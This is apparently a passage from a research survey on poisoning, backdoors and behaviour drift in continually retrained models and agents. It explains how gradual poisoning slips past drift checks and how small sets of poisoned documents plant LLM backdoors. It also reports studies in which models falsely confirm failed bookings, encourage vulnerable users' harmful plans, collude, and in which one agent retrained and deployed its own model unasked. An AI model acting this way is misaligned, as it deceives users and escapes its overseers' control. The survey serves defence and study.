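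In the gradual version, called "boiling frog", the attacker increased traffic by 5% a week, and the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Three such increases compound to about 16%, not far below the single-week figure, but no week differs much from the one before. The detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. When the attacker increased traffic by 15% a week, the detector rejected far more at first, but after a month its rejection rate fell to a similar level. By then it was screening each week's data with a model trained on poisoned data.

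A week-on-week check misses an attacker who raises traffic gradually. For example, if a pipeline accepts new training data when average traffic is within 10% of the previous week's, an attacker who adds 5% a week passes the check every time.

| Week | Traffic (start = 100) | Change from previous week | Change from fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% (accept) | 5% (accept) |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5% (accept) | 10.3% (reject) |
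| 3 | 115.8 | 5% (accept) | 15.8% (reject) |
| 10 | 162.9 | 5% (accept) | 62.9% (reject) |

The weekly check never flags the attack, because each accepted week becomes the standard for the next. A fixed reference catches the attack in week 2, but it would also reject legitimate growth of 5% a week. A person then has to look at the cause and decide whether to approve a new reference. If software updates the reference automatically, the check becomes a slower version of the weekly one.

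The multi-week results come from simulated traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much from week to week that the detector didn't work consistently even without an attacker. They chose stable simulated traffic as an easy case in which the detector ought to succeed, so its failure there is informative. But the experiment doesn't show how quickly a gradual attack would work on a real network.

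Other detectors may be harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems that retrain online and use autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal data. They found these detectors more robust to poisoning, so the success rates for the network monitor can't be assumed to hold for retrained detectors in general.

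### Attacks on the drift detector

An attacker might want a drift alarm to go off early, while the poisoned records are still in the training window, or not to go off at all. With the population stability index, the number of fake records needed to trigger an early alarm can vary widely. Suppose the streaming service has 10,000 subscribers, split evenly between light and heavy listeners. An attacker would need to add about 7,600 fake light listeners to push the index past 0.2. But if engineers have not guarded against the infinite value that a new category produces, a single record in such a category could be enough.

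To avoid an alarm, an attacker has to change the data gradually. If the share of light listeners rises from 50% to 75% in five weekly steps of five points, the index between one week and the next never exceeds 0.013, but the index between the final week and the original training data is 0.27.

There is little experimental evidence on this kind of poisoning. Korycki and Krawczyk injected false drift. Sadeghian and colleagues placed a corruption filter before their detector and simulated faults. In neither study did an attacker time a live system's training run so that it would pick up poisoned records. That attack looks feasible against a pipeline with a simple trigger, but its success rate is unknown.

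### Backdoors in language models

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier research on language models usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, say 0.1%. Under this assumption, attacking a larger model would be less practical, because larger models train on more data and the attacker would need more documents.

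Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure.

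The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 already indicated noticeably damaged output, and the phrase raised it by more than 200.

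Automated pipelines rarely pre-train models, so the fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on a mixture of harmless instructions, refusals of harmful requests, and poisoned examples in which the model complies with harmful requests containing the trigger phrase. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

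The poisoned models still refused harmful requests that didn't contain the phrase, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests. A gate with a good set of refusal tests would pass such a checkpoint unless one of the tests included the phrase. This is a serious weakness for an alignment-relevant system, because anyone who knows the phrase could bypass a safeguard that had passed its tests.

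Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In an experiment where a trigger phrase made the model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack's success rate slowly fell. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why. The backdoor can persist if the training data still contains the poison. *DPOison-VL* (2026) trained a small model that handles images and text for five passes over a dataset with 8% poisoned examples. The attack was strong by the second pass on most tasks, and later passes didn't remove it. A pipeline that keeps poisoned records in its training window may therefore renew the backdoor with each update.

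### Poisoned votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could insert false information into a model through upvotes and downvotes. These look safer than uploaded text because the model writes every answer and many honest users also vote. The attacker words questions so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, and upvotes that answer when it appears. Training then makes the false answer more likely, sometimes even when another person asks a normal question.

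The simulation used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Of the 2,000 rated answers in the training set, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. In one test, the false claims described an imaginary animal. The model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts.

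For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The starting rate was high because small models often guess wrong on such questions. When only 100 poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push in the same direction, while the honest ones mostly concern other topics and so don't cancel them out. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

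The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On the imaginary animal and the financial news, it went back to its earlier answers even when 40% of up to 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Few attackers could supply half of a popular service's feedback. Code was the exception, and after the standard attack with 200 ratings, 60% of the model's programs contained a known security flaw that the attacker had upvoted. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. That would be a problem for safeguards, because a safety-trained model can usually still comply with a harmful request, so votes that favour compliance would resemble the coding case more than the imaginary animal. This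 is an inference, as the study did not test whether poisoned ratings weaken refusals.

The effect also depended on the training method. The main results used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, the effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable, but both figures are far below 51%.

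Work from 2026 also gives a mixed picture:

- *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in DPO training. The two models tested learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. Both still improved on the benchmark that a developer would check.
- *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result that an attacker may need to add a large set of poisoned preferences to mislead this kind of training. It also notes that the effect of preference data on a model's behaviour is indirect and hard to predict.
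- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that some reinforcement learning takes its reward from a fixed rule, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. With no outside ratings in the pipeline, an attacker has none to poison.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that a small group of users could shift a narrow behaviour the model already has, but they are weak evidence that such a group could make the model repeat an invented fact in ordinary conversation.

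### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to restrict where training data comes from. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a page of engineering guidance, recommends using only trusted sources and recording who changed what data and when. It also recommends comparing each new model with earlier versions on a consistent test set and keeping versioned copies of the data for rollback. The guidance includes no measurements of the drawbacks, but in a system meant to learn from its users, excluding untrusted users would in principle remove most of the fresh data. Rewards based on fixed rules avoid this problem only for tasks with answers that a program can check.

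**Caps on each user's influence.** In the financial-news test, 100 poisoned ratings were enough. If a service counted at most five ratings per account in each update, the attacker would need 20 accounts, which would be inconvenient but would hardly stop them. A cap that resets with every update also lets the same accounts contribute again. A cap works better if it covers a long period and the service makes new accounts hard to create. The closest theoretical support comes from *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, which derives limits on what an attacker can achieve against a detector that learns continuously. Poisoning can become arbitrarily difficult if the attacker is suitably constrained. Researchers still need to measure how much a cap would harm language models, including by discarding useful feedback from frequent users.

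Nelson and colleagues proposed protecting spam filters from harmful training messages with a test called Reject On Negative Impact. The test trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if including it causes many more errors on a validation set. In a preliminary experiment, it rejected every broad attack message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack because that attack makes the filter misclassify a future message that is not in the validation set.

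Huang and colleagues later measured how the defence affects accuracy on clean data. A spam filter trained on 1,000 messages, with none removed, correctly classified 98% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam. When the defence removed the messages it rejected before training, the figures were 95% and 87%. The defence also requires several extra training runs for every message, which take little computation for a filter that counts words but are impractical for a large language model.

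Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to the data. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox.

**Statistics that resist outliers.** Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the variance in their network monitor with a measure based on medians. The median of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 is 12, and it stays 12 if an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000, while the mean rises from 12 to about 209. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, and its error rates on clean data were almost the same as before. This is the best trade-off in these experiments, but it depends on the attacker's data being extreme and a minority. With language models, some of the most valuable examples are also unusual, so a filter that removes rare conversations could remove the few in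 which the model refuses a dangerous request.

**Keeping old data.** Huang and colleagues describe an earlier result on detectors that accept any point within a fixed radius of a centre and then move the centre to the average of all the data so far. The number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the centre. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker always adds one at the very edge. Each new point moves the centre by the radius divided by the total number of points, so moving it a distance D takes about

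1,000 × (e^(D/R) − 1) points

where R is the radius. A move of one radius takes about 1,700 points and a move of five takes about 147,000. If the detector instead gives every new point a fixed weight of one thousandth, and so gradually forgets its old data, five radii take only 5,000 points. The price of a long memory is that the detector also adapts more and more slowly to honest change, which was the reason for retraining it.

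This protection does not straightforwardly apply to backdoors in language models. An attacker who wants to shift an average has to outweigh the old data, but Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor.

**Quarantine and delay.** A pipeline can hold new data for some weeks before training on it. This gives staff time to find fake accounts and slows the attacker's feedback. It could also help against targeted attacks on a spam filter, since the team could test held messages against mail that arrived later. A delay alone won't stop gradual poisoning if the pipeline still compares each batch only with the one before. It also keeps the model some weeks out of date, which matters little for general conversation but a great deal for fraud detection. The experiments described here measured neither the benefit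 nor the drawback.

### How far the attacks carry over to live systems

Researchers in these experiments know which training method the system uses and can be sure their poisoned data reaches the system. A real attacker has to get past spam controls, duplicate removal, sampling and any filters the company has not published. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training. Hillel and colleagues trained only open models and acknowledge that commercial services may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

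There is some evidence of attempts to poison live systems. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, reported at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter, in which spammers reported large amounts of spam as legitimate. These were attempts at poisoning through user ratings, and they may not have succeeded. Huang and colleagues observed in 2011 that the known attacks on deployed spam filters mostly tried to get disguised messages past the existing filter, which is easier than retraining it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users provoked into abusive posts in 2016, is often cited as a public system that people corrupted on purpose, but it is unclear how much of its behaviour came from retraining.

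None of this is a well-documented case of someone implanting a backdoor in a deployed language model through its automatic updates. The lack of such cases is only modestly reassuring, because a successful backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger phrase, and a gradual attack looks like ordinary drift. One advantage for defenders, Souly and colleagues argue, is that the attacker must choose the poisoned examples first and the defender can examine the data and the model afterwards. A team has this advantage only if its pipeline keeps the exact data used to train each checkpoint.

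## Experiments on how learning from feedback changes a model's behaviour

A model's behaviour can get worse even when all its training data come from honest users. Experiments suggest that training may reward bad behaviour directly, or may weaken good behaviour as a side effect of teaching something else.

### Two ways that ordinary use changes a model

A company wants its chatbot to be useful, but it can only count signs of satisfaction, such as thumbs-up ratings, so it uses these as the reward signal. Suppose a chatbot tries to book a flight and the booking fails, but the user can't see the failure. If 30% of users would approve of an honest report and 80% would approve of a false confirmation, training pushes the model towards the false confirmation, even though the users rate honestly. This is reward hacking, and it raises the score the company monitors.

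The other mechanism needs no faulty rating. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the answers in the new examples more probable by minimising

L(θ) = −Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the new examples. If none of the prompts is harmful, L doesn't depend on what the model does with harmful ones. But the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that improves the model's recipes may also weaken its refusals, and nothing in L pushes back.

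### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the first mechanism in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the Llama model on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, the method used in the vote-poisoning experiments, and repeated this until the reward stopped rising. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

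When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and it told users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

For the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made most users resistant. The background text for vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and the simulator rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged their harmful plans. The text for other users described them as independent, and the simulator rated their conversations differently. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving the rest appropriate advice.

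Some invented approval rates help to explain why such a small share can be enough:

| What the model does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges caution to everyone | 70% | 40% | 69.4% |
| Encourages everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Encouraging everyone would greatly lower the score, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can raise it by encouraging only the group that responds with higher scores. A team monitoring average approval would see it rise by one percentage point.

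Ordinary safety tests missed the change because their questions contained few signs of a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxicity. Scores often barely changed even when all users were exploitable, and when only 2% were, they did not differ from the original model's. The learned behaviour resembles an unintentional backdoor, since signs of a vulnerable user trigger it.

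The researchers' attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Adding general safety examples to each training round, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce it but improved the benchmark scores, which could give a team false confidence. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead. Reading that model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either, because the model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

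### Training on real people's reactions

Later work with real users found the same mechanism but milder behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reactions that users gave to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, giving the predicted score a different weight in each. All three versions also kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They assigned users at random to the versions and tested each on at least a million prompts.

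| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The 28% gain in hearts amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages. A gate based only on hearts would have selected the version with the largest loss of helpfulness.

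The safety score also fell in both versions. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom reward them, and filtering the training data hardly helped. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias, and a pipeline that learned from hearts alone would not have that reward.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reaches a more cautious conclusion about user signals. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question, and to give one at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Reward models built from these signals therefore favoured long answers and the kind of flattery that made OpenAI's GPT-4o notorious in 2025. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these models as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

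*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of what a model learns from people's ratings. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on ratings collected two years earlier, then invited 530 of the original raters back to compare versions without knowing which was which. After a single round of fine-tuning, average ratings on a 100-point scale rose by 4.3 points for a model trained on everyone's preferences and 5.8 for one that also adapted to the individual. On a scale of 1 to 10, sycophancy rose by 0.50 and a tendency to act like a friend by 0.63.

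But answers also became more specific, which is an improvement. Kirk and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait was associated with users' ratings, holding the other traits and answer length constant. By their estimates, the extra sycophancy would account for about one point of the increase in ratings and the extra specificity for about two. This is a rough calculation from correlations, but it suggests that most of the gain didn't come from flattery.

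*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when users stated a belief. The training did not use live feedback, so the result applies to a feedback pipeline only if users' ratings push the model toward warmth, as they did in PRISM-X.

### Refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data

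Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration of the second mechanism in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and tested them on 330 harmful requests. The share of answers that received the worst harm rating from GPT-4 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. More aggressive training settings generally reduced safety further.

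In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. After 200 training steps on 1,600 harmless examples, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

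The effect depended heavily on the type of data. On the seven main models, all 21 LoRA runs with Alpaca crossed the 10-point line, with a median rise of 22 points, while training on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, but with between 54% and 84% after full fine-tuning on general instructions or code.

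Refusals can start to weaken very early in training. In one set of runs where they weakened, compliance rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first 25 steps (200 examples). Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26. A team therefore has to test each new checkpoint, because a good result last week is weak evidence about this week's candidate, even if the data are similar.

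Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in all 138 versions, including those that had become less likely to refuse. Just before the answer began, however, those less-refusing versions kept a median of 38% of the original separation.

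*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly locates the damage in a refusal mechanism near the model's output, and argues that this explains why refusals are fragile and recoverable. If so, repairing the model may take less work than reteaching it what is harmful.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuning reduced safety less consistently than in earlier experiments. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for five passes over each of five datasets and tracked task accuracy, which rose in nearly every case. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started, the 4-billion-parameter model became safer, and only the smallest model became less safe on average.

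Some of the apparent harm came from measurement error. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, models often answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Conclusions also changed with the choice of judge and benchmark. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had already found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up.

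The two 2026 studies may disagree less than they appear to. Cao and colleagues stopped after 1,600 examples, less than one pass over the larger datasets that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. In both studies, safety was usually falling at that stage. A pipeline that makes short, frequent updates could keep stopping at the worst point for safety. Neither study tested a long chain of such updates, so it isn't clear whether the safety losses would add up or level off.

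Findings also conflict on whether training on maths problems weakens safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but the same model kept refusing harmful requests after Cao and colleagues trained it on those problems. Different training settings or judges might explain this. In any case, a team can't assume an update is safe just because the training data is harmless and narrow.

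To limit the loss of refusals during fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250 such examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. RefusalGuard, a training method meant to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, preserved refusals much better than standard LoRA. However, in a harder test with harmful training data, it reduced one model's accuracy on maths problems to 63.5%, compared with 72.5% under LoRA.

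### Agents that train on their own experience

Some agents produce their own training data. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several of these systems, including Absolute-Zero, in which one model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way for 200 steps and checked their responses to harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually during training, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

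After training on tasks related to its recent failures, a computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. A short course of safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Several Absolute-Zero models started from versions that had not had the usual chat-assistant training, so they had less learned caution to lose than a commercial chatbot. But safety also fell in a self-trained agent based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had gone through that training. It is therefore credible that self-training tends to reduce safety, though the size of the loss may be different in commercial chatbots.

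### Agents that change through memory

Other agents keep the same weights but store notes about past tasks, which they read before starting new ones. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint would not undo the resulting drift in behaviour, because the change is in the notes.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect notes on strategies over three rounds of software tasks. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%. Successful harmful responses rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so the agent failed at many of the requests it no longer refused. Telling it to treat its notes only as references raised refusals to 66.9%. The experiment compared a prompt with notes to one without, so some of the drop in refusals might come from adding any long block of coding advice.

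In another test, a customer-service agent behaved safely for dozens of simulated conversations, then deteriorated suddenly at round 60. It had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, so the monitored score rewarded the drift. The researchers checked only ten test queries every ten rounds, which is enough to notice a collapse but not to estimate how often one would happen.

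*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied a milder change: whether an agent keeps using a calculation tool that makes its answers more reliable but carries a larger penalty. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points. The agent lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, so it netted 0.5 with the tool and 1.0 without. On hard problems, worth 5 points, using the tool raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Over five rounds, the agents saw more and more easy problems and then tried hard ones.

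| Model | Tool use, start → round 5 | Accuracy on hard problems, start → round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with DPO to use the tool | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The decline in tool use is a firmer finding than the accuracy results, which fluctuated between rounds. Performance on easy problems hardly changed, so a monitor that sampled mostly easy work would have missed the problem. The extra training had given the agents a useful habit, but a few rounds of contrary experience in the prompt undid it.

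The same team put eight agents in a game where they could profit by colluding if enough of them joined in. When four were enough, prior training against collusion cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with reinforcement learning. The rate then climbed over three rounds as agents saw others succeed. When six or eight had to take part, early failures made agents less likely to collude.

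A re-evaluation suggests caution about results from any single run. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, August 2026) repeated web-browsing experiments with two established memory methods, running each setting three times. The methods increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points.

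The order of tasks mattered even more. The benchmarks happened to put easier tasks first, and in that order one method raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which could have been chance. Real users don't sort their requests by difficulty, and when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, performance fell 4.5 points below that of an agent with no memory.

Early chance events help explain the variation. When a map website failed to load, an agent sometimes estimated the distance with a formula for straight-line distances on a globe. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the method, and the earlier it did so, the more often it used it later. Better feedback and clearer instructions for writing notes recovered 31% of the lost performance.

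Ye and colleagues measured task success, not safety. But if notes about maps can spread in this way, a note that weakens a safeguard probably could too, and whether it does may depend on which user comes first. A team would have to repeat its safety tests over several runs and task orders to find out.

### Do simulated users and small models exaggerate the effect?

Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated users were unrealistic, particularly those who had good experiences after following harmful advice. They argue that the result requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad behaviour. This is a reasonable argument for taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish how often a deployed model would find and exploit such users.

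Kirk and colleagues tested the objection by having GPT-4o play each of their human participants. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the people, and sycophancy raised a model's ranking by about the same amount in both groups. The simulation therefore didn't exaggerate people's average preference for sycophancy.

The simulation did much worse with individuals. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. This weakness matters for the finding about the vulnerable 2%, which depends on differences between individuals. The studies with real people found more flattery and premature goodbyes, but targeted manipulation of vulnerable users has been shown only in simulation.

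Model size gives only partial reassurance. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour increase in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the LoRA runs where Cao and colleagues found that refusals weakened, Qwen3-8B ended up complying with 23% to 34% of harmful requests, and Qwen3-32B with 13% to 22%, up from 2%. The memory experiment showed drift in a 480-billion-parameter model, but it did not test how months of weight updates would affect a model that size.

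## An experiment in which an agent retrained its own model unasked

The researchers in these experiments built the training or memory loop themselves and observed the results. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that was given an ordinary fault to fix. Although nobody had told it to train anything, the agent fine-tuned the model it ran on and put the new version into service.

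### The task and the repair

The experiment used an open-weights model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights so others can download, run and alter it. One copy powered the coding agent, which did standard software-engineering work. A separate copy powered an application the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded their weights from the same checkpoint.

The application translated plain-language requests into a query language called kelp. For example, a request to add a column containing each rating minus 1.09 should produce `kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`. Irregular had invented kelp, so it was presumably absent from the model's training data. The application scored 0% on test queries that the researchers had held back, so any later success would have to come from the agent's repair.

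The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had the application code, evaluation and training tools, the weights and the means to deploy a new model, so it could change either the software around the model or the model itself. It traced the wrong outputs to the shared model, trained that model further and replaced it with the new version, which then powered both the application and every future instance of the agent.

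*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, separates changes that improve the current piece of work from changes that persistently alter how an agent handles later tasks, and counts only the second kind as self-evolution. In the kelp experiment, a single update did both because the application and the agent shared a checkpoint. The agent need not have intended to change itself, since trying to fix the translations is enough to explain what it did. Irregular defines agentic self-modification by the lack of an explicit instruction to train, update weights or deploy a model, regardless of motive.

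A person started the maintenance task, but nobody decided to update the model. Unlike a drift monitor, this trigger has no threshold for an engineer to set, and the company running the system may not know it has a retraining pipeline.

### What made retraining more or less likely

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the problem within the application. For a translator like this one, that might mean adding a page of kelp's syntax rules to the prompt. The agent's capability also mattered a great deal. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code repository suggested it.

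Irregular's executive summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a team can't use it to work out which precaution would help most. But clear documentation and an easy fix in the code only make the agent less likely to choose retraining, whereas removing its permission to overwrite the weights makes that particular repair impossible.

The agent was less reliable at completing the full update than at proposing it. To complete an update, an agent has to assemble suitable training examples, run the training without errors, check the result, save it in a format the server can load, and switch the server to the new model. If an agent managed each step 80% of the time, it would finish only about a third of its attempts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

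Hyperagents, an agent built to improve itself by rewriting its own instructions, has failed in a similar way on some open models. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that it produced only empty or broken patches when run on models including Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These trials were preliminary, and rewriting instructions differs from fine-tuning, but the results suggest that carrying out a useful change to an agent is harder than thinking of one.

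This unreliability gives little protection to a company that uses such agents often. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent proposes retraining in one maintenance task out of ten and completes a third of those attempts. It would then replace the model in about 3% of tasks, and the chance of at least one replacement over 100 independent tasks would be about 97%. A half-finished update may also cause trouble, for instance by leaving an untested checkpoint where a later process will load it.

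### What else changed in the shared model

Irregular demonstrated two side effects of letting an agent choose the training data and deploy the result.

The retrained model could memorise sensitive information and repeat it in later answers. This might happen if an agent built its training examples from customer records or from a configuration file that contains a password. Restricting access to the original data, or deleting it, would not stop the model from repeating what it had memorised. The company would have to withdraw the checkpoint and any later checkpoint trained from it.

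The other side effect was that the model lost a learned refusal. This is credible because refusals often weakened in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on harmless data. The kelp experiment further shows that an agent can cause such a change during routine maintenance, when nobody expects the model to be different afterwards.

Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model. Suppose a company runs the kelp translator, a customer-service chatbot and a coding agent from one checkpoint. The engineer who asked for the repair tests the translator, sees far better results and closes the ticket. The chatbot now refuses fewer requests, but its owners never asked for a new model and have no reason to test it that day. The next coding agent also runs on the altered weights, so if someone asks it to investigate the chatbot, it will have the same fault as the chatbot.

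These demonstrations show that an agent can leak a secret or lose a refusal, but not how often this would happen during ordinary repairs. Even one unnoticed loss may matter, though, if the refusal serves as a safeguard.

### Permission for each step and permission for the update

Training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering work, but Irregular argues that together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised.

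| Agent may train | Agent may deploy | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Switch between checkpoints that already exist |
| Yes | No | Produce a new checkpoint for someone else to judge |
| Yes | Yes | Put a checkpoint that nobody has examined into service |

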